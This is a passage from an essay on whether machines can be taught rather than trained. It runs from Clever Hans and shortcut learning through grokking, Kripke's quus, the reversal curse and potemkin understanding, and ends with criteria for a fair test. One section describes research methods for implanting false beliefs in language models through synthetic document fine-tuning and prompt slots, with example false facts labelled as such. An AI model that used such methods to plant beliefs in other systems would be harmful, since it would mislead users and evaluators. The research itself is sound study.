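Next he used blinders to find out how the answers reached the horse. Hans was right in 89% of the tests in which he could see the questioner, and in 6% of those in which he certainly could not. (Popular accounts often mix up the two experiments. Horse Journals' *How Clever Hans Challenged What We Know About Horse Intelligence*, for instance, gives the 6% as the score when von Osten did not know the answer.)

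Pfungst eventually noticed that people bent their heads and trunks slightly forward after asking a question, which cued Hans to start tapping. When Hans reached the right number, they unknowingly jerked their heads up very slightly, which cued him to stop. Pfungst learned to make these movements deliberately and could then get Hans to tap any number without asking him anything.

In four years Hans had learned a remarkable skill, spotting movements that the circus manager missed, but he hadn't learned arithmetic. Von Osten had rewarded him for stopping at the right number, and Hans could do that by watching for the jerk. The new problems didn't expose this because only the arithmetic was new. The questioner still knew the answer, so the cue was still there. A shortcut is a cue that goes with the right answer in training but isn't what the lesson was about. A held-out test can expose a shortcut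 only if the cue is missing or misleading in the test.

Turing's proposal to use a teacher who knows nothing of the machine's workings would not have helped, because strangers gave Hans the same cue. The questioner had to be someone who didn't know the answer. Carl Stumpf, the professor who led the investigation, also suggested asking Hans for the cube root of 729. Von Osten never asked such questions because he kept strictly to what he had taught. If Hans had tapped nine times, his correct answer would have been evidence against his understanding, since he had apparently never been taught cube roots.

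### Shortcuts in neural networks

Neural networks have done much the same. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes a network trained to find pneumonia in chest X-rays from two American hospital systems. Its score was how often it would rank a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without, so guessing would score 0.5. The network scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two systems, but 0.815 on X-rays from a third system, in Indiana.

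The likely reason is that 34.2% of the X-rays from one training hospital showed pneumonia, against 1.2% from the other. Someone who ignored the lungs and ranked X-rays only by hospital would have scored 0.861 on the combined test. Networks could also identify which hospital an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time. To check whether networks learned to use this difference, Zech and colleagues built training sets in which the two hospitals' pneumonia rates were either equal or differed tenfold. With the tenfold difference, the network scored higher on new X-rays from those hospitals than it did with equal rates, but no higher on X-rays from Indiana.

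The Indiana set had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. Knowing the hospital doesn't help when every X-ray comes from the same one, so the score of 0.815 suggests that the network, unlike Hans, didn't rely entirely on a shortcut and had also learned something about lungs.

A network can take a shortcut with one kind of picture and not with another. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) traced which parts of a photograph led two classifiers to their answers. The first, an older type of program rather than a neural network, recognised horses largely by a source tag in the corner of about a fifth of the horse pictures. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the program's answer changed from "car" to "horse". The second, a neural network, recognised horses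 by the horse and its rider, but for some pictures of aeroplanes it used the padding that software had added at the edges to make the pictures square. Both classifiers had excellent test scores, and researchers had used these pictures for years before anyone noticed the tags.

The problem persists in newer systems. *MIRAGE* (2026) reports nearly the reverse of Pfungst's experiment, in which the score collapsed when he removed the cue. Researchers instead withheld what the questions were about, asking four leading models of the time, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, about images without showing them the images. The models described images that weren't there and reasoned from the descriptions. In every case they kept more than half of their usual accuracy, so a model that normally scored 70% would still have scored over 35%. Lucky guesses may account for part of that, and the models did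 score higher with the images. The result reflects on the tests at least as much as on the models, because it means that someone can answer many supposedly visual questions from the wording alone.

Models may also have seen a question before. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that models do better on published mathematics problems than on equivalent new ones, and that the gap tends to be larger for models more likely to reproduce the published problems word for word.

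A machine can also reach a correct answer by an invalid method. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) examined models' correct answers to science problems and found that between 8.2% and 44.1% of them, depending on the model, relied on invalid methods. The model might try numbers until one fitted, or start from a plausible answer and check it. Such methods were rare on ordinary problems (2.2%) but common at olympiad level (28.3%). This matters for the olympiad training, which rewarded an answer found by trial and error as much as one that was derived.

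The label "invalid" is a little harsh. An engineer who finds the root of an equation by trying values has to understand the problem well enough to know what to try, so some of these answers may show a different kind of understanding from the one the examiner wanted. Even for the worst model, the label did not apply to more than half of the correct answers.

Sometimes researchers can tell the two routes apart by looking inside the model. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning in language models, describes one such case, in which a model is asked which country the author of *Emma* was born in. A model that works out the answer forms an internal representation of Jane Austen on the way, while one that takes a shortcut goes straight from the wording to "England". The survey also describes models that ignore the order of the numbers in a subtraction. They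 get the answer right when the problem follows the usual template but fail when the premises are shuffled.

### From memorising to a general method

If researchers can find a general method inside a network, they no longer have reason to suspect that the network has only memorised or taken a shortcut. They have done this most completely for small networks that do modular arithmetic, in which the count starts again after a fixed number, so that 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour clock.

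In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on part of a table of such sums and tested them on the rest. With division on a 97-hour clock, a network trained on half the table got nearly all of that half right within 1,000 training steps. Its accuracy on the other half showed almost no improvement until about 100,000 steps, and took nearly a million to reach the same level. They called this "grokking", after a word the novelist Robert Heinlein invented for understanding something deeply.

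In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out what such a network does. They trained a network to add on a 113-hour clock, using about 3,800 (30%) of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. The network soon got all of these right. It did badly on the other 9,000 or so for around 10,000 passes through the training data, and then its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%.

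The method they found inside works by turning numbers into angles:

1. Place each number on a circle, like an hour on a clock face. The number a goes to the angle wa, and the network records cos(wa) and sin(wa). Here w is 2πk/113, where k is a whole number that sets how many times the numbers go round the circle.
2. Combine the two numbers a and b with the formulas cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
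3. Give each possible answer c the score cos(w(a+b−c)). The score is highest, at 1, when c is the right answer.

On a 12-hour clock each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. Then

cos(w(9+5)) = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

sin(w(9+5)) = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87

These are the cosine and sine of 60°, the angle of two o'clock. The answer 2 scores 1, the neighbouring answers 1 and 3 each score 0.87, and the answer 8, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1.

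With 113 hours, neighbouring hours are only about 3 degrees apart, so a wrong answer next to the right one would score 0.998, almost as much as the right answer. The network avoids this problem by using five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adding up the scores. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbours about −2.

Nanda and colleagues checked this by removing parts of the computation. The network's performance fell to chance when they removed the waves at those five frequencies (values of k), but improved slightly when they removed nearly all the others instead.

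They could also follow the method as it formed. The network had memorised its training sums by about pass 1,400. Over the next 8,000 passes it built the circle method alongside the memorised answers, while its score on new sums stayed low. That score rose sharply only when the memorised answers faded. This happened because the training rule kept pushing the weights towards zero, and the circle method needs smaller weights than memorised answers do. Without some pressure of this kind, the networks never got the new sums right.

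A held-out test can therefore underrate a machine as well as overrate it. Anyone who tested this network at pass 9,000 would have concluded that it had only memorised its training examples, although it had already learned most of a general method.

The sudden improvement is poor evidence of understanding in itself, even though it looks like a pupil finally seeing the point. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found the same delayed jump in linear regression, which fits a straight line to data and which nobody would credit with insight. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced the delay with images and language and removed it from arithmetic, so it seems to depend largely on the conditions of training.

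Training also doesn't always lead to a general method. On one of the more complicated formulas that Power and colleagues tried, the networks only memorised, even when trained on 95% of the table. When training does lead to a general method, the score doesn't show which method the network learned. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites work in which different training settings led networks to different methods for the same sums.

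### Addition, or one table?

It goes too far to say that Nanda and colleagues' network understands addition. The network has 113 input symbols, one for each number from 0 to 112, so there is no way to give it 200 + 5. Although it can be trained, it can't be taught in the sense that matters here, because nobody can tell it that the clock now has 12 hours, as someone could tell the keeper of EQUATION about gravity on the Moon.

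It isn't even clear that such a network learns addition. Power and colleagues gave their networks numbers as bare symbols, and they point out that addition on a 96-hour clock and multiplication on a 97-hour clock (leaving out zero) then look exactly alike. A 5-hour clock shows why. On it, the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 3 are successive powers of 2 (2⁰, 2¹, 2² and 2³), since 8 comes round to 3. To multiply two of them, you add the exponents, going back to 0 when you reach 4. So 2 × 3 = 1 is the same fact as 1 + 3 = 0 on a 4-hour clock, with the symbols renamed. A network that learned this table would have learned a pattern that adding and multiplying share, and it could not tell from the table which of the two it was doing. A child who adds can tell, because she knows that putting three apples with two apples makes five apples.

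Still, the network has more than a memorised table. The circle method captures how 12,769 sums depend on one another, and the network worked out 9,000 of them from the rest. It differs from a memorised table as EQUATION differs from LOOK-UP. The general method and the ability both cover all of this table and nothing else, so the model-based and ability-based accounts hardly differ here, and any subject the network may understand is very small.

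The method is also narrow because it depends on the subject. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) notes that the waves Nanda and colleagues found are specific to modular addition, although networks trained on some other tables of combinations can use a related, more general idea.

### The pupil who went on wrongly

Nanda and colleagues could check every entry in the table because it is finite. Ordinary addition has infinitely many cases, so a test can cover only some of them, and a machine or a pupil that passes could be following a rule that gives different answers in the untested cases. Ludwig Wittgenstein made this problem famous in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953).

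Wittgenstein imagined a teacher who trains a pupil to write out series of numbers on orders such as "+1" and "+2". The pupil does the exercises and tests correctly for numbers up to 1000. But when the teacher asks him to continue "+2" beyond 1000, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. The teacher objects, and the pupil says that he went on in the same way. He seems to have taken the order as we would take "add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, 6 up to 3000, and so on". Pointing to the earlier examples doesn't help, because they fit his rule as well as ours. Wittgenstein compared him to someone who naturally responds to a pointing hand by looking from the fingertip to the wrist.

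The pupil's answers up to 1000 were all correct. In his discussion of reading, Wittgenstein resisted the idea that what separated this pupil from an ordinary one was a hidden act of understanding when the order was first grasped. He imagined people, or other creatures, trained as reading-machines to say written words aloud whether or not they understand them. A beginner occasionally gets a word right by accident. Later he gets most of them right, and the teacher says that he can read. Wittgenstein thought that the question of which word he really read first has no answer, because what changed was how the beginner generally behaved. He suggested that the question could have an answer for an actual machine, because we might say that it began to read once we had connected certain parts with wires.

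Researchers watched the parts of the 113-hour network throughout its training, but there is still no first sum that it really worked out. The circle method grew over thousands of passes, while the network still relied heavily on memorised answers. So Wittgenstein seems to have been right that a pupil has no first moment of understanding, but wrong to expect one in a machine. Looking inside a machine does not reveal such a moment when its method develops gradually.

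### Quus

Saul Kripke turned Wittgenstein's remarks into a sharper argument in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose that you have never added numbers as large as 57. You now work out 68 + 57 and answer 125. A sceptic says that you should have answered 5, because by "plus" you have always meant a different function, quus:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

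x quus y = 5, otherwise.

Every sum you have ever done fits both functions, so your past answers can't show that you meant plus. If you reply that you learned a general method, such as counting out two heaps of marbles, pushing them together and counting the result, the sceptic can ask how you know that by "count" you didn't mean something that also departs from ordinary counting at 57. You might instead say that you were always disposed to answer 125. Kripke objected that your dispositions run out, since some numbers are too long to take in before you die, and that they include mistakes. Someone who regularly forgets to carry is disposed to give wrong answers, but we say that he adds badly, not that he is correctly computing another function.

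We can look inside a machine and rule out many rival rules, which is a real advantage over studying Wittgenstein's pupil. EQUATION's formula has no special clause for falls longer than 57 seconds, and nobody who looked inside the 113-hour network found one for large numbers. Kripke doubted that this settles which rule a machine follows, since any physical machine is finite and can break down. A pocket calculator with eight digits shows an error when someone adds 1 to 99,999,999. We say that it is adding but has run out of room, rather than correctly computing a function whose value there is "error", because we know what its makers intended.

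A trained network makes this harder. Its makers may well have intended addition, but they supplied examples instead of writing the rule, and the sceptic says that examples will fit both functions. The network for the 113-hour clock was trained on about 3,800 sums, and each of the other 9,000 or so could have had any of 113 answers, so the number of answer tables that agree with the training examples has more than 18,000 digits. The network learned the right table not from the examples alone but because of a bias in the network and its training rule, including the pressure towards small weights. The random-label experiment shows that this kind of bias is not overwhelming, since similar networks will also fit nonsense if trained on it.

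People have preferences of this kind too. Nearly every child who has learned "+2" writes 1002 after 1000, though no amount of teaching up to 1000 rules out other continuations. So the argument proves too much, because if it shows that a machine doesn't understand addition, it also shows that no child or mathematician does. Wittgenstein himself accepted that people can follow rules. He said that there is a way of grasping a rule without interpreting it, and that we show it in what we call following the rule and going against it in actual cases.

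The more sensible conclusion is that later evidence can overturn any attribution of understanding, whether to a person or to a machine. Kripke's own solution is close to this. We may say that someone means plus when their answers agree with ours often enough, and we withdraw the claim if they start to answer 5. This standard doesn't exclude machines. Some followers of Wittgenstein would object that rules belong to a community's customs, and that a machine takes no part in them. That objection is weaker now than it was in 1953, because machines can now ask for a reason or point out somebody else's mistake in ordinary language.

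In practice, though, pupils and machines need different tests. Mancoridis and colleagues' point about exams applies here. People don't actually take "plus" to mean quus, so a short test is enough for a child. A network's built-in biases differ from ours, so its tests should include cases that look odd or pointless to a human examiner.

Asking for the rule as well as the answer also helps. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) describes a test in which three models, including OpenAI's o3, had to solve puzzles with coloured grids and state the rule they used. The stated rule nearly always matched the grid the model produced, whether or not the grid was correct. When a model gives a right answer but a strange rule, the examiner can detect a shortcut before it leads to a wrong answer. Asking for the rule wouldn't have revealed the misunderstanding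 of Wittgenstein's pupil, who would have said that he was adding two.

One wrong answer doesn't show that someone lacks understanding, since a tired accountant who says that 68 + 57 is 115 still understands addition. It matters more whether the errors form a pattern and whether the person can see the mistake when someone explains it. Wittgenstein's pupil can't, which is a better reason for thinking that he hasn't understood "+2" than his writing 1004. A long record of correct answers doesn't guarantee understanding either. Thousands of people had watched Hans answer correctly, but Pfungst needed only 31 sums to which nobody else knew the answer to show that Hans could not add.

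## What does a language model gain when it is taught something new?

Pfungst could test Hans fairly because he controlled what the horse could see and hear. It is harder to control what a language model has already read, so it can be hard to tell where a right answer came from. Researchers avoid this problem by inventing facts. If they make up a film director called Daphne Barrington and a model can name her film, it must have learned that fact from them. They can then test what else the model can do with it.

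### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, on short sentences about invented celebrities. For one group of 30, the name always came before the description, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*". For another group the description came first, as in "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne". The model saw 30 wordings of each fact, all in the same order. The researchers then asked new questions in both orders:

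| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% correct | 0.0% correct |
| Description first | 96.7% correct | 0.1% correct |

(The 50% is low partly because it is harder to match a whole description than a name.)

The model could answer who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, but not what Uriah Hawthorne had composed. For celebrities whose names came before their descriptions in training, the model, when given the description, assigned the right name no higher a probability than a random one. Using models of other sizes and families didn't help, and neither did using many more training sentences. The researchers also added a third group of celebrities who appeared in both orders, so that the model could learn that such facts are reversible, but it didn't.

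The training rule explains much of this. A model trained to predict the next piece of text learns to produce "the director of *A Journey Through Time*" after "Daphne Barrington". It is never trained to produce her name after the title, so nothing makes her name more probable there. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that models could answer reversed questions only if their training had explicitly made them predict the thing asked for. Human memory is also partly one-way, since most of us say the alphabet much more slowly backwards. But someone who had read 30 sentences about Daphne Barrington's film would surely do better than chance at picking her name from a list.

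Berglund and colleagues found signs of the same problem with real people. They asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities, which it did 79% of the time. They then gave it the parent from each of the resulting 1,573 parent-child pairs and asked for the child. GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but when given her name, it could not name her son. It named the child in only 33% of the pairs, even with ten attempts at each. If GPT-4 could recall these relationships in both directions, it would have scored close to 100%, because it had supplied the parents' names itself. OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 not to reveal information about individuals, which would lower its score, but Llama-1 models without such training showed a similar gap.

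Despite the curse, models easily infer "B is A" when "A is B" is in the prompt. They don't make that inference when they learn the fact. The 2026 study *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* trained models on controlled sets of relations and reached a similar conclusion, that the failures came from the order of the words in training, not from a failure to grasp what an inverse relation is.

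The test also has to use statements that stay true when reversed. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) notes that "B is A" doesn't always follow from "A is B". A dog is an animal, but an animal need not be a dog, so a model that reversed every sentence it read would often be wrong.

Researchers have found several ways to reduce the curse. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model that learns by filling in gaps in a text, scored about 80% on a test where Llama scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, so the sentence about Barrington would become "*A Journey Through Time* of director the is Daphne Barrington". They argue that more data alone won't solve the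 problem, because a few facts appear constantly but most appear rarely, often in only one order. A survey, *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), still lists the curse as a typical failure and notes that the remedies all work by exposing the model to both orders.

It is less clear that these remedies add any understanding. Coda-Forno and colleagues looked inside models that passed reversal tests and found little sign of a single stored fact that the model could use in either direction. The evidence better fitted two separate entries, one for each order, which would make the remedy more like adding rows to LOOK-UP than giving it a formula. On an ability-based account, this might not matter as long as both answers are right. But separate entries could affect the model's later behaviour. If someone tells the model that a different person directed the film, the correction might change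 one entry but not the other. Coda-Forno and colleagues describe their look inside as minimal, so this prediction still needs to be tested.

### The same facts in the prompt

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared the two ways of teaching. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, the same material either through fine-tuning or in the prompt, and asked it the same questions. On reversed questions about Berglund and colleagues' celebrities, the model was nearly perfect when the facts were in the prompt. The fine-tuned model got close to 0%, although it only had to rate the right name above three wrong ones. A model that had never seen the facts scored near chance, so on this test fine-tuning was worse than no teaching. The fine-tuned model had learned which names tended to be answers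 during training, and it preferred those names whatever the question.

How a model is taught a fact affects what it can use when it answers. If the fact is in the prompt, the model has the whole sentence and can work from either end of it. After fine-tuning, the sentence is gone, and all that remains is a change in the weights that made certain continuations more probable. If training never practised a consequence of the fact, the model has to draw on something other than that change to produce it.

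The prompt also has an advantage over fine-tuning beyond reversals. In another test the model was taught, for example, that all glon are yomp and all troff are glon, and had to choose among six statements about how troff and yomp are related. The fine-tuned model did better than chance, perhaps because some valid conclusions look so much like the training sentences that it can produce them by association alone. The model did much better when the sentences were in the prompt.

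Lampinen and colleagues' richest test used 110 real categories of animals and objects, with their properties, but replaced the nouns, adjectives and verbs with nonsense words. Dogs became "gruds", mammals "abmes" and warm-blooded "rony". The model got 2,200 short documents about this world. Fine-tuning now produced some correct reversals, though still far fewer than the prompt did. The researchers suggest that related facts help. If a model has learned that birds include eagles, also learning that eagles have wings gives it a second way to get from eagles to birds.

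The celebrity experiments therefore seem a little unfair as tests of understanding, because almost nothing in a list of unrelated celebrities depends on anything else. A fact seems easier to use when it belongs to a subject, although Lampinen and colleagues warn that the model may reach it indirectly through association rather than logic. Neither way of teaching worked well when the only information about a category was which larger category it belonged to, and the model had to infer the rest.

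As a remedy, they had a model read the material in the prompt and write out what followed from it, then added these conclusions to the training texts. Fine-tuning on the enlarged set worked about as well as putting the material in the prompt for the celebrities, and in many cases better for the nonsense animals. So fine-tuning can teach a model to use a fact flexibly if someone, who may be the model itself, works out the consequences first, and a good pupil does some of this while reading.

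Models can't always use what is in the prompt either. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) tested whether models could learn from a prompt how a set of items is arranged, such as along a line, and then use that arrangement in another task. Models with publicly available weights did poorly, even after seeing successful examples. Leading commercial models did better, especially when the arrangement was a line, but still made mistakes.

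### Implanted facts

A model can also use a fact from the prompt without accepting it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make models accept false facts, such as that cakes bake at 450°F (about 230°C) instead of 350°F (about 175°C). They measured how deeply the models "believed" these facts. In this sense, a model believes a fact if it behaves and is organised internally as if the fact were true.

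The researchers tried three methods. The first was to put the fact in the prompt, using the best of 20 persuasive prompts. The second was to edit only the weights that link a subject to an object, in this case cake baking to a temperature. The third was synthetic document fine-tuning. A language model wrote 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, set in a world where everyone bakes cakes at 450°F. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights, on these documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

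They measured depth in three ways:

1. Use in distant inferences. They asked the model to write code for a smart oven, to describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, or to estimate a bakery's equipment budget, which depends on how fast hot ovens wear out.
2. Resistance to challenge. They told the model that its training had included something false and that it should reason from first principles. They also had it look for errors in a text that assumed the fact, and had another model argue against the fact for four turns.
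3. Internal similarity. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to separate true statements from false ones. Then they checked on which side of the line the implanted fact fell.

The prompted model used the false facts widely but often dropped them when challenged. Editing particular weights did badly on almost everything. Fine-tuning on documents usually did well on all three measures. Giving a reasoning model more time to think hardly changed this. In one case, the model noted that 350°F is the common advice but still chose 450°F.

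How well a fact took hold depended mostly on how plausible it was. To look for subtler internal differences, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model and trained a stricter probe to distinguish false statements from true ones in general.

| Kind of false fact | Example | After fine-tuning on documents |
|---|---|---|
| Event later than the model's training data | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Took hold, and the strict probe missed all of them |
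| Plausible earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson refused to join LIV Golf in 2022 | Took hold, and the strict probe missed three of five |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly held up in behaviour, but the strict probe could tell |
| Blatant error | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law | Often gave way under challenge, and the strict probe could tell |

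Even the strict probe may have picked up a trace of the synthetic documents' wording rather than disbelief, since those documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.

Two of these measures are weaker evidence of understanding than they look. Success in distant inferences is less impressive because the documents came from a detailed description of the imaginary world that already included some of the consequences. As in Lampinen and colleagues' remedy, someone had done part of the model's work in advance. That can't explain all of the model's success, since code for an oven looks very little like a news article.

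Resistance to challenge is even more doubtful as evidence of understanding. A cook who still insists on 450°F after four rounds of good objections is learning poorly, and Turing wanted a machine that someone could correct by argument. Slocum and colleagues wanted stubbornness because safety researchers sometimes need a model to keep believing something false during a test. A model that understood baking would resist bad arguments and yield to good ones, and here the good arguments were against the implanted fact. The prompted model may therefore have behaved more sensibly by giving in. Or it might have given in to any argument, which one could check by arguing badly against true facts.

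Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to combine the two ways of teaching. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on documents about thousands of false facts, and put each document's fact before it in a marked slot in the prompt. They wanted the model to treat any new fact in that slot as something it already knew. They counted a response as belief only if it acted on the fact without mentioning the prompt. On simple questions about facts not used in training, the share of such responses rose from 9% before training to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. The belief held up less well under push-back than in models fine-tuned on a single fact.

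The 9% understates how often the original model could use the facts. When its answers accepted a fact, they almost always named the source, which disqualified them. The rise from 9% to 86% is therefore partly due to the model no longer citing the source, and a pupil who says "according to the textbook" may understand the matter as well as one who doesn't. In a further stage, Sutradhar and Roger rewarded the model for leaving out the source, and they caution that this reward makes their measure less trustworthy.

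They also found that a lesson can teach more than the teacher meant. They asked models whether each of 24 real and 24 fictional things was real, including Hogwarts and places they had invented themselves. Models fine-tuned on documents about a single false fact had become worse at telling real things from invented ones. The model trained on thousands of facts kept most of this ability. Scores on three standard tests hardly changed for any of the models, so those tests would not have revealed the damage. (Narrow training can also change a model's conduct broadly, which matters more in ethics.)

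### Potemkin understanding

To find out what a lesson achieved, a tester has to know which questions to ask. Mancoridis and colleagues use the term "potemkin understanding", after Potemkin villages, which were only façades, for cases where a machine passes an exam made for people but misunderstands the concept in a way that people don't. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that it didn't rhyme.

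Their doubts about such exams apply even when the questions are new to the model. (*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) points out that they may not be, since the model's training data may have included the complete set.) A model that gets 95% on one random sample of exam questions should get about 95% on another. But we set exams to learn about other things, such as whether a medical student will treat patients well, and long experience supports that inference only for people.

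A model that misapplies a concept could have a wrong but consistent idea of it, or no consistent idea at all. To distinguish these cases, Mancoridis and colleagues asked models to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked in a separate query whether it was an example. GPT-4o's answers conflicted about 32% of the time, compared with 50% for random answers. Answers from o3-mini, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering, conflicted about 2% of the time.

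In another test, a model that had answered a question correctly wrote five related questions, answered them, and then graded its answers. Its grades differed from the expected ones 31% of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues call their rate a lower bound on misunderstanding, because a model can also overlook its own errors. That seems too strong. In their illustration, Claude correctly answers that two people are third cousins if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers, but then marks this answer wrong. Many people who know what a cousin is would make the same mistake. The two tests also may not measure the same thing, since o3-mini rarely contradicted itself in the first test but did worse than GPT-4o in this one.

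A post on the discussion forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, repeats the objection that people can also define things they can't apply, and adds several others. Oddly, the paper's examples of psychological biases came from 40 posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. The LessWrong post also says the published error rates are twice the real ones, and halves them all. The paper doubles a rate only where guessing would succeed half the time, so halving is right for the judging task, but the 40% error rate for producing examples probably needs no correction.

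The most serious criticism in the post is that Mancoridis and colleagues gave no human scores. They claim that models fail in ways people don't, and give examples of mistakes that people who understood would not make. But nobody measured how often people who can define a concept go on to misapply it. The post's author plausibly guesses that people would do better than the models. Researchers often leave out this comparison. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language model benchmarks, recorded 305 with no human baseline and 146 with one.

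Mancoridis and colleagues tried making the exam harder, so that a model had to classify several examples correctly as well as give the definition. This only modestly changed how often models "understood". But they counted a model as understanding only if it then got ten further questions right. A pupil who is right 90% of the time, with independent mistakes, would get all ten right only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

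Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on current models, but related tests suggest that the gap has narrowed without closing. *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) gave models coloured-grid puzzles, each built on a concept such as "above and below" and each with ten test cases. Qwen3.5-27B solved at least one case in 93.21% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23.17%. Its average accuracy was about 63%, so if it had been equally likely to fail on every case, it would have solved all ten in only about 1% of the puzzles (0.63¹⁰). It therefore seems to have grasped some of the rules reliably and others weakly or not at all, and an average score doesn't show this.

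*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) compares how well models judge whether given cases satisfy a rule with how well they list the cases that do. In the simplest kind of task, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus judged 93% to 96% of cases correctly, but scored 26 and 8 percentage points lower, respectively, on listing. Both had a large gap on code. The models produced these results without reasoning first, and reasoning closed the gap where the model could carry out the rule step by step. People have this kind of gap too, since they recognise more capital cities than they can list.

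Newer models can have trouble with definitions too. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) found that models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 were generally better at rejecting wrong definitions than at accepting right ones. In some cases GPT-5.2 reasoned correctly and then gave the wrong verdict, which looks more like a failure to use its own reasoning than ignorance of the term.

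A model can fail to apply what it knows without lacking the ability to do so. For example, a model might correctly say that a shopper can't know that the milk in a sealed carton is sour, and then predict that she will put it back on the shelf. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026), models scored between 21.0 and 71.9 percentage points lower on questions about what people will do, or whether they acted reasonably, than on questions about what those people know. Further training and help in the prompt each recovered some of this loss. If a hint is enough to make a model apply what it knows, a test without the hint underestimates its ability, although a model that always needs the hint hasn't fully mastered the subject.

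Answer keys can't always distinguish these cases. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) found that models that did well on established tests struggled with tasks in invented languages. It credits models with some abstraction based on meaning, but concludes that comparing their answers with a key or with human scores is not enough.

### Teaching a false law of gravity

A model can learn a fact without being able to use it, or use it without understanding it, and a tester can measure each separately. Slocum and colleagues taught a model a false inverse-cube law of gravity. A direct question shows whether the model can state the law. A tester could check whether it can use the law by asking how much weaker gravity becomes when the distance doubles. The false law gives an answer of 2³, or eight times, instead of four. The model passed tests of roughly this kind, since it used the false law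 in physics problems, but it also identified the law as false when asked to criticise a text that contained it.

Understanding the law would involve seeing what else has to change. Under an inverse-cube law, a small nudge to a planet in a circular orbit would send it spiralling into its star or away into space, so there should be very few planets left to discover around other stars. The fine-tuned model's false belief did affect its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find such planets, which suggests that it had made some connection of this kind. But Slocum and colleagues had to decide, when they designed their documents, whether a year on Earth would still be the same length, so they described the imaginary world in detail, including some of the law's consequences. When a model gives one of those consequences, it may only be repeating what it read. To measure understanding, the teacher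 would have to leave some consequences out of the lesson and see whether the model can supply them.

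## How could one test whether a machine can be taught, and not only trained?

A fair test of teachability has to rule out several ways a machine could succeed without being taught. For example, a teacher can leave some consequences out of a lesson so that the machine can't simply repeat them, but the machine might have already learned them in its original training.

### What a fair test needs

The experiments with Clever Hans, neural networks and language models suggest six requirements:

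1. The subject should be absent from the machine's earlier training. Otherwise the lesson may only bring out what the machine already knew. A test before the lesson isn't enough to check this, because a model can hold a fact and fail to produce it, as the reversal curse shows.
2. There should be few lessons. Given enough examples, even a table like LOOK-UP covers almost every case that comes up. The limit isn't there to reward speed, since a slow pupil may end up understanding as well as a quick one.
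3. The lessons should contain explanations as well as examples, and the tester should find out what the explanations add. If the machine does equally well without them, it has shown only that it can learn from examples.
4. The teacher should correct the machine by argument, and should sometimes argue badly. Suppose a machine changes its answer after 90% of sound objections and 85% of unsound ones. The quality of the argument then makes a difference of only 5 points, and the rest is agreeableness.
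5. The test should require transfer, i.e. success on cases that differ in kind from those in the lesson. Hans got new sums all the time, but his cue was always there.
6. The tester should check retention by coming back once the lesson is no longer in the prompt and other lessons have followed it. Until then the machine may only be looking things up. But understanding doesn't require lasting change, so the tester should report retention separately.

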